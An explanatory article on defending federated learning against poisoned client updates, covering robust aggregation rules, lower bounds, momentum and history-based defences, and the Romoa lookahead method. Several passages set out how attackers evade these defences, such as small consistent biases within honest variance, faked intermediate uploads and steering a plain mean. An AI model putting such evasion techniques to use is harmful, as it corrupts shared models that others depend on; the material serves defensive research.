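# Lookahead defences against poisoned updates in federated learning, and the fairness cost of excluding participants

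## How a federated learning server combines updates, and how updates are poisoned

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations that hold them. A central server runs the training. Each participant, or client, such as a phone or a hospital, trains the model on its own data and sends the server only an update, which is the change this training made to the model's parameters. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind models for phone keyboards and photo apps, where the useful data are also private.

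The server never receives the clients' data, so it cannot check what data an update was computed from. A malicious client can send an update that damages the shared model, and so can a client with faulty hardware or corrupted files. Researchers have designed many procedures for deciding which updates to trust. Any procedure that rejects updates can reject honest ones, and a client whose update is rejected loses its influence on the model.

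Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, distinguish two settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other small devices, typically a million to ten billion. The server picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for each round, and a given phone will probably take part only once. In cross-silo learning, 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, train together, and most of them take part in every round. A defence that relies on clients' past behaviour therefore has much more data on each client in cross-silo learning.

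### One round of federated averaging

A round begins when the server selects clients and sends them the current global model. Each client trains that model on its own data for a while and returns an update. The server then applies an aggregation rule, its procedure for combining the updates, and changes the global model accordingly. In federated averaging, the original method of McMahan and colleagues, the rule is a weighted mean:

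$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the global model at round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples client $k$ holds, and $n$ is the sum of $n_k$ over the clients in the round.

Suppose the model has a single parameter, with value 2.0, and three clients take part. Clients A and B hold 100 examples each and C holds 200, so their weights are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. After local training, A sends an update of +0.2, B sends +0.4 and C sends +0.3. The weighted mean is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.30, so the new global parameter is 2.30.

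Now suppose B is malicious and wants the parameter at −8, a change of −10. A and C together contribute 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20, so B has to contribute −10.2. With a weight of 0.25, B sends −40.8, which makes the mean exactly −10. B could reach any other value the same way, and even without knowing what A and C sent, it could push the parameter as far as it liked. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that if the server forms any linear combination of the updates with non-zero weights, a single client can make the result equal any vector it chooses. Adjusting the weights does not help unless the server sets the attacker's weight to zero, which requires knowing who the attacker is.

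The server receives only the result of a client's training, not the examples or the individual steps. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes over them in batches of ten takes 300 training steps, then sends the server one vector.

### Kinds of poisoning and the usual threat model

A poisoned update is one that an attacker has made to damage the global model. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a client's training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then runs the normal training program. In model update poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly, as B did. This is more powerful, because the attacker can send any update that bad data could have produced, and many others. The worst case is a Byzantine client, a term from distributed computing for one that may send anything, through malice or fault.

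Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack lowers the global model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack, or backdoor, changes the model's answers on inputs the attacker chooses and leaves its other answers unchanged. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learns to label green cars as birds. A server that monitors overall accuracy may not detect a targeted attack, which may also need fewer malicious clients because it requires a smaller change to the model. The two categories can overlap, because an attack aimed at a feature that happens to occur in every test image is in effect untargeted.

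Most papers on defences share a threat model, a set of assumptions about what each party knows and can do. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a typical one. The attacker controls some clients, which may be fake accounts or honest participants it has taken over. It knows the server's aggregation rule and can read every honest client's update before writing its own. The server is secure but does not know how the attack works or how the clients' data are distributed. Most clients are honest.

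That last assumption is hard to do without. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, note that with $f$ Byzantine clients out of $n$, no algorithm can in general guarantee even an approximate solution to the honest clients' problem once $f \geq n/2$. If the clients split into two equal camps, each consistent with itself, the server cannot tell from the updates which camp is honest. The assumption that the server is trustworthy is different, because no aggregation rule could stop a corrupted server from poisoning the model.

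How much damage one malicious client can do depends on the setting. Avent and colleagues point out that one compromised phone among millions may be insignificant, but one compromised member of a small consortium could have an enormous effect and can attack in every round.

### Comparing updates, and the standard robust rules

An update to a model with $d$ parameters is a vector of $d$ numbers, and defences mainly compare two updates $a$ and $b$ by Euclidean distance or cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between them, $\|a-b\| = \sqrt{\sum_k (a_k-b_k)^2}$. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, $\langle a,b\rangle / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, where $\langle a,b\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Cosine similarity ranges from 1 for the same direction to −1 for opposite directions.

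Distance and cosine similarity can rank the same updates differently. For example, let $a=(1,1)$, $b=(3,3)$ and $c=(1,-1)$. The distance from $a$ to $c$ (2.0) is smaller than the distance from $a$ to $b$ (about 2.8), but the cosine similarity of $a$ is 1 with $b$ and 0 with $c$. Cosine similarity ignores length, so a check that uses it alone would accept an update that points in the right direction but is a thousand times too long. Distance depends on both length and direction, so a large distance doesn't show which of them is wrong.

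The standard robust rules replace the weighted mean with an aggregate that a minority of clients cannot shift arbitrarily far. In their usual form, they count each client once, regardless of its $n_k$.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that clients sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean removes the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages what is left:

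$$g_k = \frac{1}{(1-2\beta)\,n}\sum_{x \in U_k} x$$

where $U_k$ is the set of values that survive for parameter $k$. That set can differ from one parameter to the next, as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026) makes explicit by writing a separate list of trimmed clients for each coordinate. A client can lose its value for one parameter and keep its value for the next.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, chooses a single client's update and discards all the others. It gives each update $V_i$ a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours,

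$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \|V_i - V_j\|^2$$

with $N(i)$ the set of those neighbours, and outputs the update with the lowest score. Blanchard and colleagues considered measuring the distance to all the updates and rejected the idea, because two colluding clients can defeat it. One sends an extreme vector that shifts the overall mean, the other sends that shifted mean, and the second vector wins. Counting only near neighbours removes the pull of the extreme vector. The proof for Krum requires $2f+2<n$, slightly stricter than an honest majority.

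Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, so it discards fewer honest updates than Krum. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof that Multi-Krum is robust when it picks the $m$ updates one at a time, but left open whether the faster version, which scores every update only once, is also robust. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first proof that it is, long after practitioners had come to prefer the faster version to Krum.

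*Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2019) brought the geometric median to this setting. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, $\arg\min_v \sum_i \|v - x_i\|$, and the server finds it by repeated weighted averaging. In the version given in *FedSECA* (2024), each client's weight at every step is proportional to $1/\|v-x_i\|$, so a distant client keeps some weight but has less than a closer one. A small floor under the distance prevents division by zero.

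In a small example for comparing the rules, five clients with equal weight send 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and −40.8 for a single parameter. The first four are honest, with a mean of 0.45, and the last is malicious. The server allows for one attacker, $f=1$.

| Rule | Result | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −7.8 | Nothing |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.3 | Single coordinates: all but the middle value |
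| Trimmed mean, one value off each end | 0.3 | Single coordinates: the extremes |
| Krum | 0.3 | Whole clients: all but one |
| Multi-Krum, $m=3$ | 0.3 | Whole clients: two of five |
| Multi-Krum, $m=4$ | 0.45 | Whole clients: one of five |
| Geometric median | 0.3 | Nothing; it shrinks influence with distance |

Every robust rule stops the attack, but only Multi-Krum with $m=4$ also recovers the honest mean, because only it gives the honest client at 0.9 its full share. Krum and Multi-Krum with $m=3$ exclude that client, meaning they give its update zero weight in the round. The geometric median only reduces its weight. Near the solution, the client at 0.9 gets a sixth of the weight of the clients at 0.2 and 0.4, and the attacker gets about a four-hundredth.

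With one parameter, dropping a client's value means dropping the client. With many parameters, the trimmed mean usually keeps some of each client's values, but it can drop all of them. The documentation for *ByzFL*, an open-source library for testing robust rules (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), includes an example with three honest updates, (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), and one attacker who sends a vector with reversed signs. Trimming the largest and smallest values in each position gives (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), while the honest mean is (4, 5, 6). The third honest client has the largest value in all three positions, so the rule drops its entire update.

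Allouah and colleagues measure the quality of such rules with a robustness coefficient $\kappa$, which bounds the squared distance between a rule's output and the honest mean as a multiple of the variance among the honest updates. With $f$ attackers among $n$ clients, no rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.125 for 10 attackers among 100 clients. In that case, the bounds of Bareilles and colleagues put Krum's worst-case $\kappa$ between about 1.2 and 6.6, and that of Multi-Krum with $m=90$ between 0.5 and 2.6. Because the bound scales with the honest variance, even a rule with a low $\kappa$ can produce an output far from the honest mean when honest clients' updates differ widely.

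### Heterogeneous data

Honest clients' updates usually do differ. McMahan and colleagues treated the fact that one user's data are not representative of the population as a defining feature of federated learning. Data are heterogeneous, or non-i.i.d. (not independent and identically distributed), when the clients' datasets come from different distributions. In a keyboard model, for example, a client whose user types in two languages will send updates unlike those of the monolingual majority. A client like this, whose update is unusual because its data are, is an honest outlier.

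Heterogeneity between clients weakens a defence in two ways. González and colleagues observe that when clients' data differ strongly, robust rules can discard honest updates as outliers, which degrades the training the rules were meant to protect. Fang and colleagues stress that a wider spread of honest updates also makes it easier for an attacker to hide among them.

Part of this damage is unavoidable. Let $G^2$ bound the average squared distance between each honest client's gradient (the direction of steepest change in its loss) and the mean of the honest gradients. Allouah and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in the worst case, any algorithm that tolerates $f$ Byzantine clients has an error of at least the order of $(f/n)\,G^2$. More training does not remove this error. When all clients draw data from the same distribution, $G$ is zero and so is the bound. The bound also applies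 to algorithms that keep a history of each client, so a defence can beat it only by using information or assumptions that the bound does not allow for.

### Secure aggregation

All the robust rules above require the server to see each client's update, which is a privacy risk because updates can leak data. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a model that takes a list of words as its input, where the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed.

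Secure aggregation closes this leak with cryptography. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) notes that averaging requires only two totals, the sum of the updates and the sum of the dataset sizes. Clients therefore add random masks to their updates before sending them, and the protocol lets the server remove the masks from the total but not from any single message. In the version that *DisAgg* (2026) describes, clients first round their updates to whole numbers in a large finite range, with negligible loss of accuracy.

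Suppose three clients have updates of 0.2, −40.8 and 0.3, and add masks of 612, −250 and −362, which sum to zero. The server receives 612.2, −290.8 and −361.7. These add up to −40.3, the same as the true updates, but the server cannot work out any client's update from the masked values. A total of −40.3 may well look suspicious, but the server cannot identify which client caused it. It can either accept the round or discard all three updates, including the two honest ones.

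*CQSA* (2026) points out that secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing individual updates and so limits its ability to detect Byzantine behaviour. The mean works under the basic protocol because it needs only the sum of the updates. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median do not work under it, and neither does any other screening that inspects one client's update at a time. Using these methods with secure aggregation requires changing the protocol or giving up some of the privacy.

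### Looking beyond the round

When the server can see individual updates, the standard rules use single-round comparison, judging each update only by its distance from, or similarity to, the others in the same round. A lookahead defence uses more than the round's final updates before it aggregates. It may observe the steps of local training, forecast what a client should send next, or estimate how an update will affect later training. Two questions are whether these methods catch attacks that single-round comparison misses, and who loses, and how much, when a server rejects an update, as Krum rejected the honest client at 0.9. Romoa, a defence from 2021, was an attempt to address both together.

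## What comparison within one round misses

Comparing updates within a single round can miss an attack that builds up over many rounds. Honest updates differ from one another, so the server must tolerate some spread, and an attacker can keep its updates inside that spread. If those updates push the model in the same direction every round, their effects add up, even though none of them looks unusual when it arrives.

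### Honest updates vary

Even clients whose data come from the same distribution send different updates, because each trains on small random batches and different batches give different gradients. Heterogeneous data add lasting differences to this random noise. *SpectralKrum* (2025) observes that, with such data, honest variation in a single coordinate approaches the detection threshold, which leaves rules like the median and the trimmed mean little margin for filtering attacks.

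Honest updates may not spread evenly around their mean either. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 16 machines with no attackers. They distributed the data at random but made each digit class half as common as the one before. With Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, the classifier reached at most about 75% accuracy, which is the combined share of the two most common classes. Each machine's gradient came from a single example, and most examples belonged to those two classes, so the rules ignored the other gradients as outliers. A server that tightens its rule to catch subtler attacks therefore risks losing honest information.

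### An attack within the normal spread

Until 2019, researchers studying these attacks assumed that an attacker had to change at least some parameters by a large amount. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small changes to many parameters could do the same harm while staying within the normal range of honest updates. The attack got past the trimmed mean, Krum, and Bulyan, which combines the two. With 20% of the workers corrupted, it degraded the accuracy of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, by 50%. A variant planted backdoors without hurting the model's accuracy. When all data come from the same distribution, the attacker can estimate the mean and spread of the honest updates from the corrupted workers' own data, without seeing the updates themselves.

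Distance-based rules fail here because large models have so many parameters. Even the most typical honest update lies far from the mean in some of them, and these deviations add up in the Euclidean distance. Suppose each of $d$ parameters varies independently with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then $2d\sigma^2$ on average. An update that is half a standard deviation from the mean in every parameter has an average squared distance of only $1.25d\sigma^2$ from an honest one, so Krum may well select it over any honest update.

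Baruch and colleagues noted that every defence of the time treated each round separately. A bias too small to detect in one round could therefore continue indefinitely.

### How small biases add up

Suppose ten clients train a model with one parameter. Honest updates have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30, and two malicious clients send −0.20 every round. The expected average falls from 0.10 to (8 × 0.10 − 2 × 0.20)/10 = 0.04, so the model moves less than half as fast as it should. Yet each malicious update is only one standard deviation from the honest mean. If honest updates follow a normal distribution, a threshold on distance from that mean tight enough to exclude the attackers would also exclude about a third of the honest updates each round.

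The robust rules do worse than the plain mean in this case. Under the same assumption, the trimmed mean with two values removed from each end is about 0.02 on average, and the median is about 0.01. Both malicious values are on the low side, so the middle of the sorted values shifts towards them, and trimming often removes honest low values instead. These rules limit the harm from an update of −40.8 but don't protect against one of −0.20.

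In real training, honest updates shrink as the model approaches its best value. Suppose the attackers adapt and always stay 0.30 below the current honest mean. The plain average is then 0.06 below the honest mean, and the model stops changing when that average reaches zero. At that point the honest clients alone would still move the parameter by 0.06 per round, but more training with the attackers present does not bring it any closer to its best value.

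Averaging each client's updates over many rounds exposes the attackers. Over 25 independent rounds, the standard deviation of an honest client's average shrinks from 0.30 to 0.30/√25 = 0.06. The attackers' average is still −0.20, so the gap of 0.30 is now five standard deviations instead of one. A cut-off halfway between the two averages would catch both attackers and wrongly flag an honest client less than 1% of the time. A smaller bias takes longer to detect. If the gap were 0.3 standard deviations in a single round, it would take about 280 rounds to reach five.

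*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) reports that earlier attack methods partly cancelled themselves out over time, and that attacks that stay consistent across rounds raise the model's error substantially.

### The lower bound for aggregation without memory

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every permutation-invariant method has this weakness. A method is permutation-invariant if its output would stay the same when the server shuffled the clients' updates within each round before using them. This class includes the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and the geometric median, as well as methods that remember past aggregates but not which client sent which update.

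The theorem assumes conditions that favour the defender. All honest clients compute gradients of the same loss function $f$, correct on average, with noise of variance at most $\sigma^2$. A fraction $\delta$ of the $n$ clients is Byzantine, and these clients can see everything but remain the same throughout training. The loss is smooth and $\mu$-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least $\mu$ everywhere and has a single minimum $x^\star$. The number of attackers must also be large enough, $\delta n \geq 4(1+\log t)$ for $t$ rounds. Then for any permutation-invariant method there is a problem on which its output $\tilde{x}_t$ satisfies

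$$\mathbb{E}[f(\tilde{x}_t)] - f(x^\star) \;\geq\; \Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}\right)$$

where $\Omega$ means "at least a constant multiple of". The number of rounds does not appear on the right-hand side, so longer training cannot remove the error. The condition on $n$ excludes small groups. With 20% attackers and 1,000 rounds it requires about 160 clients, so the theorem does not literally apply to the ten-client example.

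The proof constructs two problems that look the same to the server but have different solutions. Take 100 clients, $\delta = 0.24$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. In problem A every client is honest. A client usually sends the gradient $\mu x$, but with a probability of 4% it draws an unusual example and sends $\mu x - 1.5$. These rare gradients move the minimum from 0 to $0.06/\mu$. In problem B the minimum is at 0 and 76 honest clients always send $\mu x$. The other 24 are malicious, and in each round about four of them send $\mu x - 1.5$, copying the random pattern of problem A. With a probability of at least one half, the attackers can keep this up for the whole run (up to 148 rounds with these numbers). The server then receives the same collection of gradients in both problems, so any answer it gives is wrong for at least one of them.

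A server that knew which client sent each gradient could tell problems A and B apart. In A, the large gradients come from all 100 clients in turn, while in B they always come from the same 24.

The attackers in the proof rarely deviate, but when they do, they send gradients five standard deviations from the mean. If a fraction $\delta$ of clients instead steadily shifted their gradients by one standard deviation, the mean would move by $\delta\sigma$ and the extra loss would be about $\delta^2\sigma^2/2\mu$. When attackers are few, this is much less than $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, so imitating rare honest events can do more harm than a constant bias.

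### Client momentum and centred clipping

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose has two parts. In client momentum, each client sends a running average of its gradients in place of the latest one:

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i + \beta\, m_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the client's new gradient and $\beta$ sets how slowly old gradients fade. Averaging over rounds reduces independent noise but doesn't remove a steady bias. With $\beta = 0.9$, the honest standard deviation in the ten-client example falls from 0.30 to about 0.07, so an attacker at −0.20 is more than four standard deviations from the honest mean. Attackers can respond by staying within the narrower spread. If they again keep one standard deviation below the honest mean, they pull the average down by about 0.014 instead of 0.06, so momentum limits the damage even without identifying them.

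The other part, centred clipping, is an aggregation rule. The server starts from a reference point $v$, normally the previous round's aggregate, and limits how far each client can pull away from it:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (m_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\right)$$

The rule leaves a client's pull unchanged if the client is within distance $\tau$ of the reference point $v$, and otherwise shortens the pull to $\tau$ without changing its direction. For the five clients used earlier to compare the robust rules (0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9 and −40.8), let $v = 0.4$ and $\tau = 0.5$. Their pulls are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.5 and, after clipping, −0.5. The result is 0.4 − 0.3/5 = 0.34, against an honest mean of 0.45. The honest client at 0.9 keeps its full influence, but the attacker still lowers the result by 0.1.

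Clipping around the last aggregate does not escape the lower bound by itself, because it keeps no record of individual clients. In a test on CIFAR-10, the attack of Baruch and colleagues lowered the accuracy of centred clipping significantly when clients used no momentum, as it did with the other rules. Client momentum is what links a client's updates over time. When the clients use it together with a sufficiently robust aggregation rule, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to

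$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

This goes to zero as training continues, so the permanent error disappears. Their proof for centred clipping covers only up to 10% attackers and has very large constants, which they did not try to reduce. The experiments tested larger shares of attackers, with 5 among 25 workers, and 11 in one attack. Momentum generally improved every rule they tried, and centred clipping with momentum performed best in almost all cases.

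### Adding up each client's updates over a window

SafeguardSGD, the method in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020), keeps the memory on the server, which adds up each worker's gradients over a short window and a long one. In each window, the server picks a reference worker whose sum lies within a set distance of the sums of more than half the workers. It then excludes any worker whose sum is more than twice that distance from the reference, and averages the current gradients of the rest.

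The method works because, over $t$ rounds, the sum of a constant bias grows in proportion to $t$, while the sum of independent noise grows in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. In the ten-client example, an attacker's sum after 25 rounds is −5.0. An honest client's sum averages 2.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5.

In the main experiment, four of ten workers were malicious. Workers using Baruch and colleagues' attack shifted the mean by 0.3 standard deviations. Training on honest gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

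| Defence | CIFAR-10 accuracy under the attack |
|---|---|
| SafeguardSGD, two windows | 91.75% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 21.43% |
| Geometric median | 22.01% |
| Krum | 21.47% |
| Krum with three attackers | 22.4% |

Four attackers in ten are more than Krum can tolerate by design, but its result hardly improved with three.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues also designed an attack against their own method. Malicious workers sent the reversed gradient, scaled to 0.6 of its length, which kept them below the thresholds. SafeguardSGD caught none of them, and accuracy fell to about 89%. At a scale of 0.7, the method began to catch some attackers and accuracy recovered. An attacker can therefore still do some damage despite the method's memory of past rounds, and how much depends on the task. On CIFAR-100, a harder version of the task with 100 classes, the attack at 0.6 brought accuracy down to 60%,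 compared with 68% under the attack of Baruch and colleagues.

The experimenters set the thresholds by first running the training task on a worker they knew to be honest, and a federated server may not have such a worker. The basic version of the method also excludes a flagged worker permanently, which Karimireddy and colleagues call a high-risk decision. A variant readmits all workers at regular intervals, so that a worker with a temporary fault can return.

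### Memory needs stable identities

These methods work only if a client's past behaviour helps predict its present behaviour. Memoryless rules can in principle cope with a different set of attackers every round, provided there are never too many at once, but methods that track clients cannot. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if the set of Byzantine clients can change from round to round, their lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. They suggest registering participants in advance, so that an attacker cannot return under a new name. SafeguardSGD's periodic resets let it tolerate some swapping of identities, as long as each identity stays stable within a window.

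Registration is realistic for a consortium of hospitals. In cross-device learning, where a phone may take part only once, the server has no record to consult and the phone has no past gradients to average.

When a server samples only some clients each round, attackers can outnumber honest clients in a round, even if the clients left out return later. In one test in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2025) use 25 clients, 5 of them malicious, and each client takes part in a round with a probability of 10%. Attackers outnumber honest clients in about 7% of rounds, and no comparison within such a round can reveal which side is honest. In their method, the server therefore stores the last momentum from every client, shrinks it slightly in each round the client misses, and aggregates the stored vectors with the new ones, so that attackers remain a minority in every aggregation.

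This method reached the highest accuracy in most of Otsuka and colleagues' tests, while ordinary federated averaging with the same robust rule collapsed within the first epoch (one pass through the data) on CIFAR-10. Rounds with a malicious majority caused that collapse, so it is not evidence about small hidden biases. The server also has to store a model-sized vector for each client, which Otsuka and colleagues acknowledge could be a problem at scale.

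### How single-round rules fare in recent tests

Researchers still regard single-round rules as vulnerable, but they disagree about how serious this attack is. Fang and colleagues concluded in 2025 that existing robust rules remain susceptible to sophisticated poisoning. Otsuka and colleagues stated in 2026 that a robust rule alone is not enough, because small perturbations within the variance of honest updates accumulate over rounds.

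In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, and they list only three of the defences as using history. They give a milder assessment of attacks that hide in the statistics of honest updates, including that of Baruch and colleagues, describing them as hard to detect but less damaging. They consider newer attacks more advanced because these search for the most harmful update that a given distance test will accept. The newer attacks also exploit the tolerance that the server must allow because honest updates vary.

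González and colleagues tested a method that clips long updates and averages each update with its nearest neighbours before taking a trimmed mean. With ten honest clients, two attackers and highly heterogeneous data, it held up well against a tuned version of the 2019 attack but did poorly against two other attacks. Their software's sample configuration gives honest clients a momentum of 0.9, which carries information over from earlier rounds, so a run with that setting does not test a method without memory.

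Different test conditions probably explain part of the gap between these results and the collapse to about 21% accuracy in 2020. Four attackers in ten can shift an average much further than two in twelve. Karimireddy and colleagues also note that small batches make the attack harder to resist, because the added noise spreads honest updates further apart. Single-round rules can therefore do well when attackers are few and honest updates are close together, but a server cannot count on either condition.

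### History, prediction and honest differences

The lower bound shows that a server needs history, but not that it needs to predict anything. Client momentum and windowed sums use only past and present gradients. Forecasting defences also use history, to predict what a client should send next, but the theorem gives no reason to expect them to outperform a running average. Evidence that they do would have to come from experiments.

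The bound applies to methods that use only the clients' gradients, so a defence can also avoid it by using other information. A server with a small clean dataset can compute its own trusted update and compare the clients' updates with it. FLTrust, one of the defences in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, works this way. Fang and colleagues object that holding such data may infringe privacy and conflicts with the purpose of federated learning.

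Heterogeneous data are a more serious problem for memory. In the ten-client example, suppose that the two clients with a mean of −0.20 are honest and that their data call for a lower parameter. Over 25 rounds their averages settle near −0.20, five standard deviations from the others, just as the attackers' did. The attackers' constant values might distinguish them, but they could add noise with the same spread as honest updates, and then no statistical test on the record could separate the two cases. Yet the server should exclude the two clients if they are malicious, which gives an average of 0.10, and keep them if they are honest, which gives 0.04. A longer record strengthens only the evidence that these clients differ from the rest, so a defence that treats lasting difference as proof of malice will exclude honest outliers more reliably as the record grows.

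Karimireddy and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming that all honest clients have the same expected gradient. Otsuka and colleagues drop that assumption, and the permanent error from heterogeneous data, described earlier, returns. Memory removes the lasting error from random noise but not this one. In their analysis, the error from heterogeneous data vanishes only when a single model can bring every honest client's gradient to zero, which they consider plausible for models with far more parameters than the data require.

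## Watching local training before aggregation: the Romoa defence

A server without a long record of each client can still collect more information within the round. If each client sent its model after every local step, the server could see how the update developed before deciding how much weight to give it. *Romoa* (Mao, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) bases its defence on this idea.

Romoa is based on two observations about poisoning. It usually slows the global model's progress and makes its learning curve fluctuate, and an attacker has to keep interfering to preserve the damage. Rules like Krum waste most clients' training effort in each round, so Romoa reduces the weight of suspicious clients instead of excluding them.

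### How the server scores a local path

In Romoa, each client keeps its own copy of the model. It trains for $\tau$ steps, each on one small batch, and uploads the whole model after every step. Only the upload after step $\tau$ goes into the new global model $\bar\theta$. In federated averaging the client would then replace its model with the global one, but here it moves only a fraction $\gamma$ of the way:

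$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \gamma\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta)$$

The server scores every client after each local step. It selects the parameters with the largest absolute values in each client's model, by default the top $1/n$ for $n$ clients. It then pools these selections and compares all clients on every parameter in the pool. With ten clients, the pool can range from a tenth of the parameters, if all selections are identical, to all of them, if none overlap.

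The server then averages the clients' current values for the pooled parameters, which gives a provisional aggregate $\bar\theta_{t'}$. For each client it takes the cosine of the angle between two displacements, both starting at the last synchronised model $\bar\theta_t$:

$$S_i = \frac{\langle \hat\theta_i - \bar\theta_t,\; \bar\theta_{t'} - \bar\theta_t\rangle}{\|\hat\theta_i - \bar\theta_t\|\;\|\bar\theta_{t'} - \bar\theta_t\|}$$

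Here $\hat\theta_i$ is client $i$'s current values. A score near 1 means the client has moved in the same direction as the average since the last synchronisation. Mao and colleagues write a separate score for each parameter. Taken literally, this would compare only signs, because the cosine between two single numbers is always 1 or −1. The formula above instead follows their diagram, which shows the angle between whole displacements.

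Two further scores cover the parameters outside the pool, layer by layer. The first is the cosine over all of a layer's parameters. The second, which Mao and colleagues call Pearson correlation, divides that cosine by the standard deviations of the entries in the two displacements. Unlike a true Pearson correlation, which is the cosine after subtracting each vector's mean, this score depends on length. If a client's displacement doubles in length while the average stays the same, the score halves. This penalises an update that points the right way but is far too long. But if the update points the wrong way, the cosine is negative and extra length brings the score closer to zero, so a large reversed update scores better than a small one.

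The server uses the three scores to compute a weight for each of the client's parameters. By default, it averages this weight equally with the one from the previous step.

### An example with two parameters and four steps

In this example, three clients train a two-parameter model with $\tau = 4$, and the pool contains both parameters. Clients A and B are honest and C is malicious. The table gives each client's displacement from the last synchronised model, in hundredths, and its cosine with the provisional average.

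| Step | A | B | C | Cosine, A | Cosine, B | Cosine, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 3 | (3, 1) | (3, 2) | (0, −2) | 0.99 | 0.91 | −0.16 |
| 4 | (4, 2) | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | 1.00 | 0.97 | −0.76 |

At step 2 the average displacement is (1.67, 0.67), and C's displacement is at an angle of 67° to it. By step 4 the angle is 140°. The server can see C diverge two steps before it aggregates. But the last row alone would also have exposed C, even to a server that compared only final updates.

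The earlier uploads would help the server detect an attacker that trained on poisoned data and disguised only its final model. But an attacker can easily disguise the earlier uploads too, because the server can't check that they come from real training. For example, an attacker that wants to end at (4, 1) can upload (1, 0.25), (2, 0.5) and (3, 0.75) on the way, so its direction never changes.

The local path adds little to the detection of a small constant bias, even if the client reports the path truthfully. The final displacement is the sum of the steps. If every step contains the same bias plus independent normal noise of known spread, that sum holds as much information about the bias as the separate steps do. In the earlier ten-client example, averaging over 25 rounds exposed such a bias, but Romoa's memory is much shorter. Each step halves the contribution of older weights, so only a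 sixteenth remains after four steps.

The provisional aggregate is also vulnerable because it is a plain mean, which one client can steer. If C uploads (−100, −200) at step 4, it dominates the average and gets a cosine of 1.00, while A and B get −0.79 and −0.88. The Pearson-type score does not correct this, since it is slightly above zero for C and negative for both honest clients. The 2021 experiments may not cover such a case, because Mao and colleagues left out the boost factor that earlier targeted attacks used to enlarge their updates, and gave attackers a stealth factor between 0 and 1 that dilutes the poison.

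### Where the name comes from

Zhang, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *Lookahead Optimizer*, proposed a method for training a single model, with no clients or attackers involved. It keeps two sets of weights. The fast weights $\theta$ take $k$ steps with any standard optimiser. The slow weights $\phi$ then move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the point the fast weights have reached, and the fast weights restart from there:

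$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} + \alpha\,(\theta_{t,k} - \phi_{t-1})$$

If the fast weights go from 2.0 to 3.0 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the slow weights move to 2.5. This partial move smooths out noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simplified quadratic loss, the slow weights settle with less variance than the weights in ordinary stochastic gradient descent at the same learning rate. On ImageNet image classification, Lookahead with $k = 5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ reached 75.1% accuracy after 50 epochs, compared with 74.4% for ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

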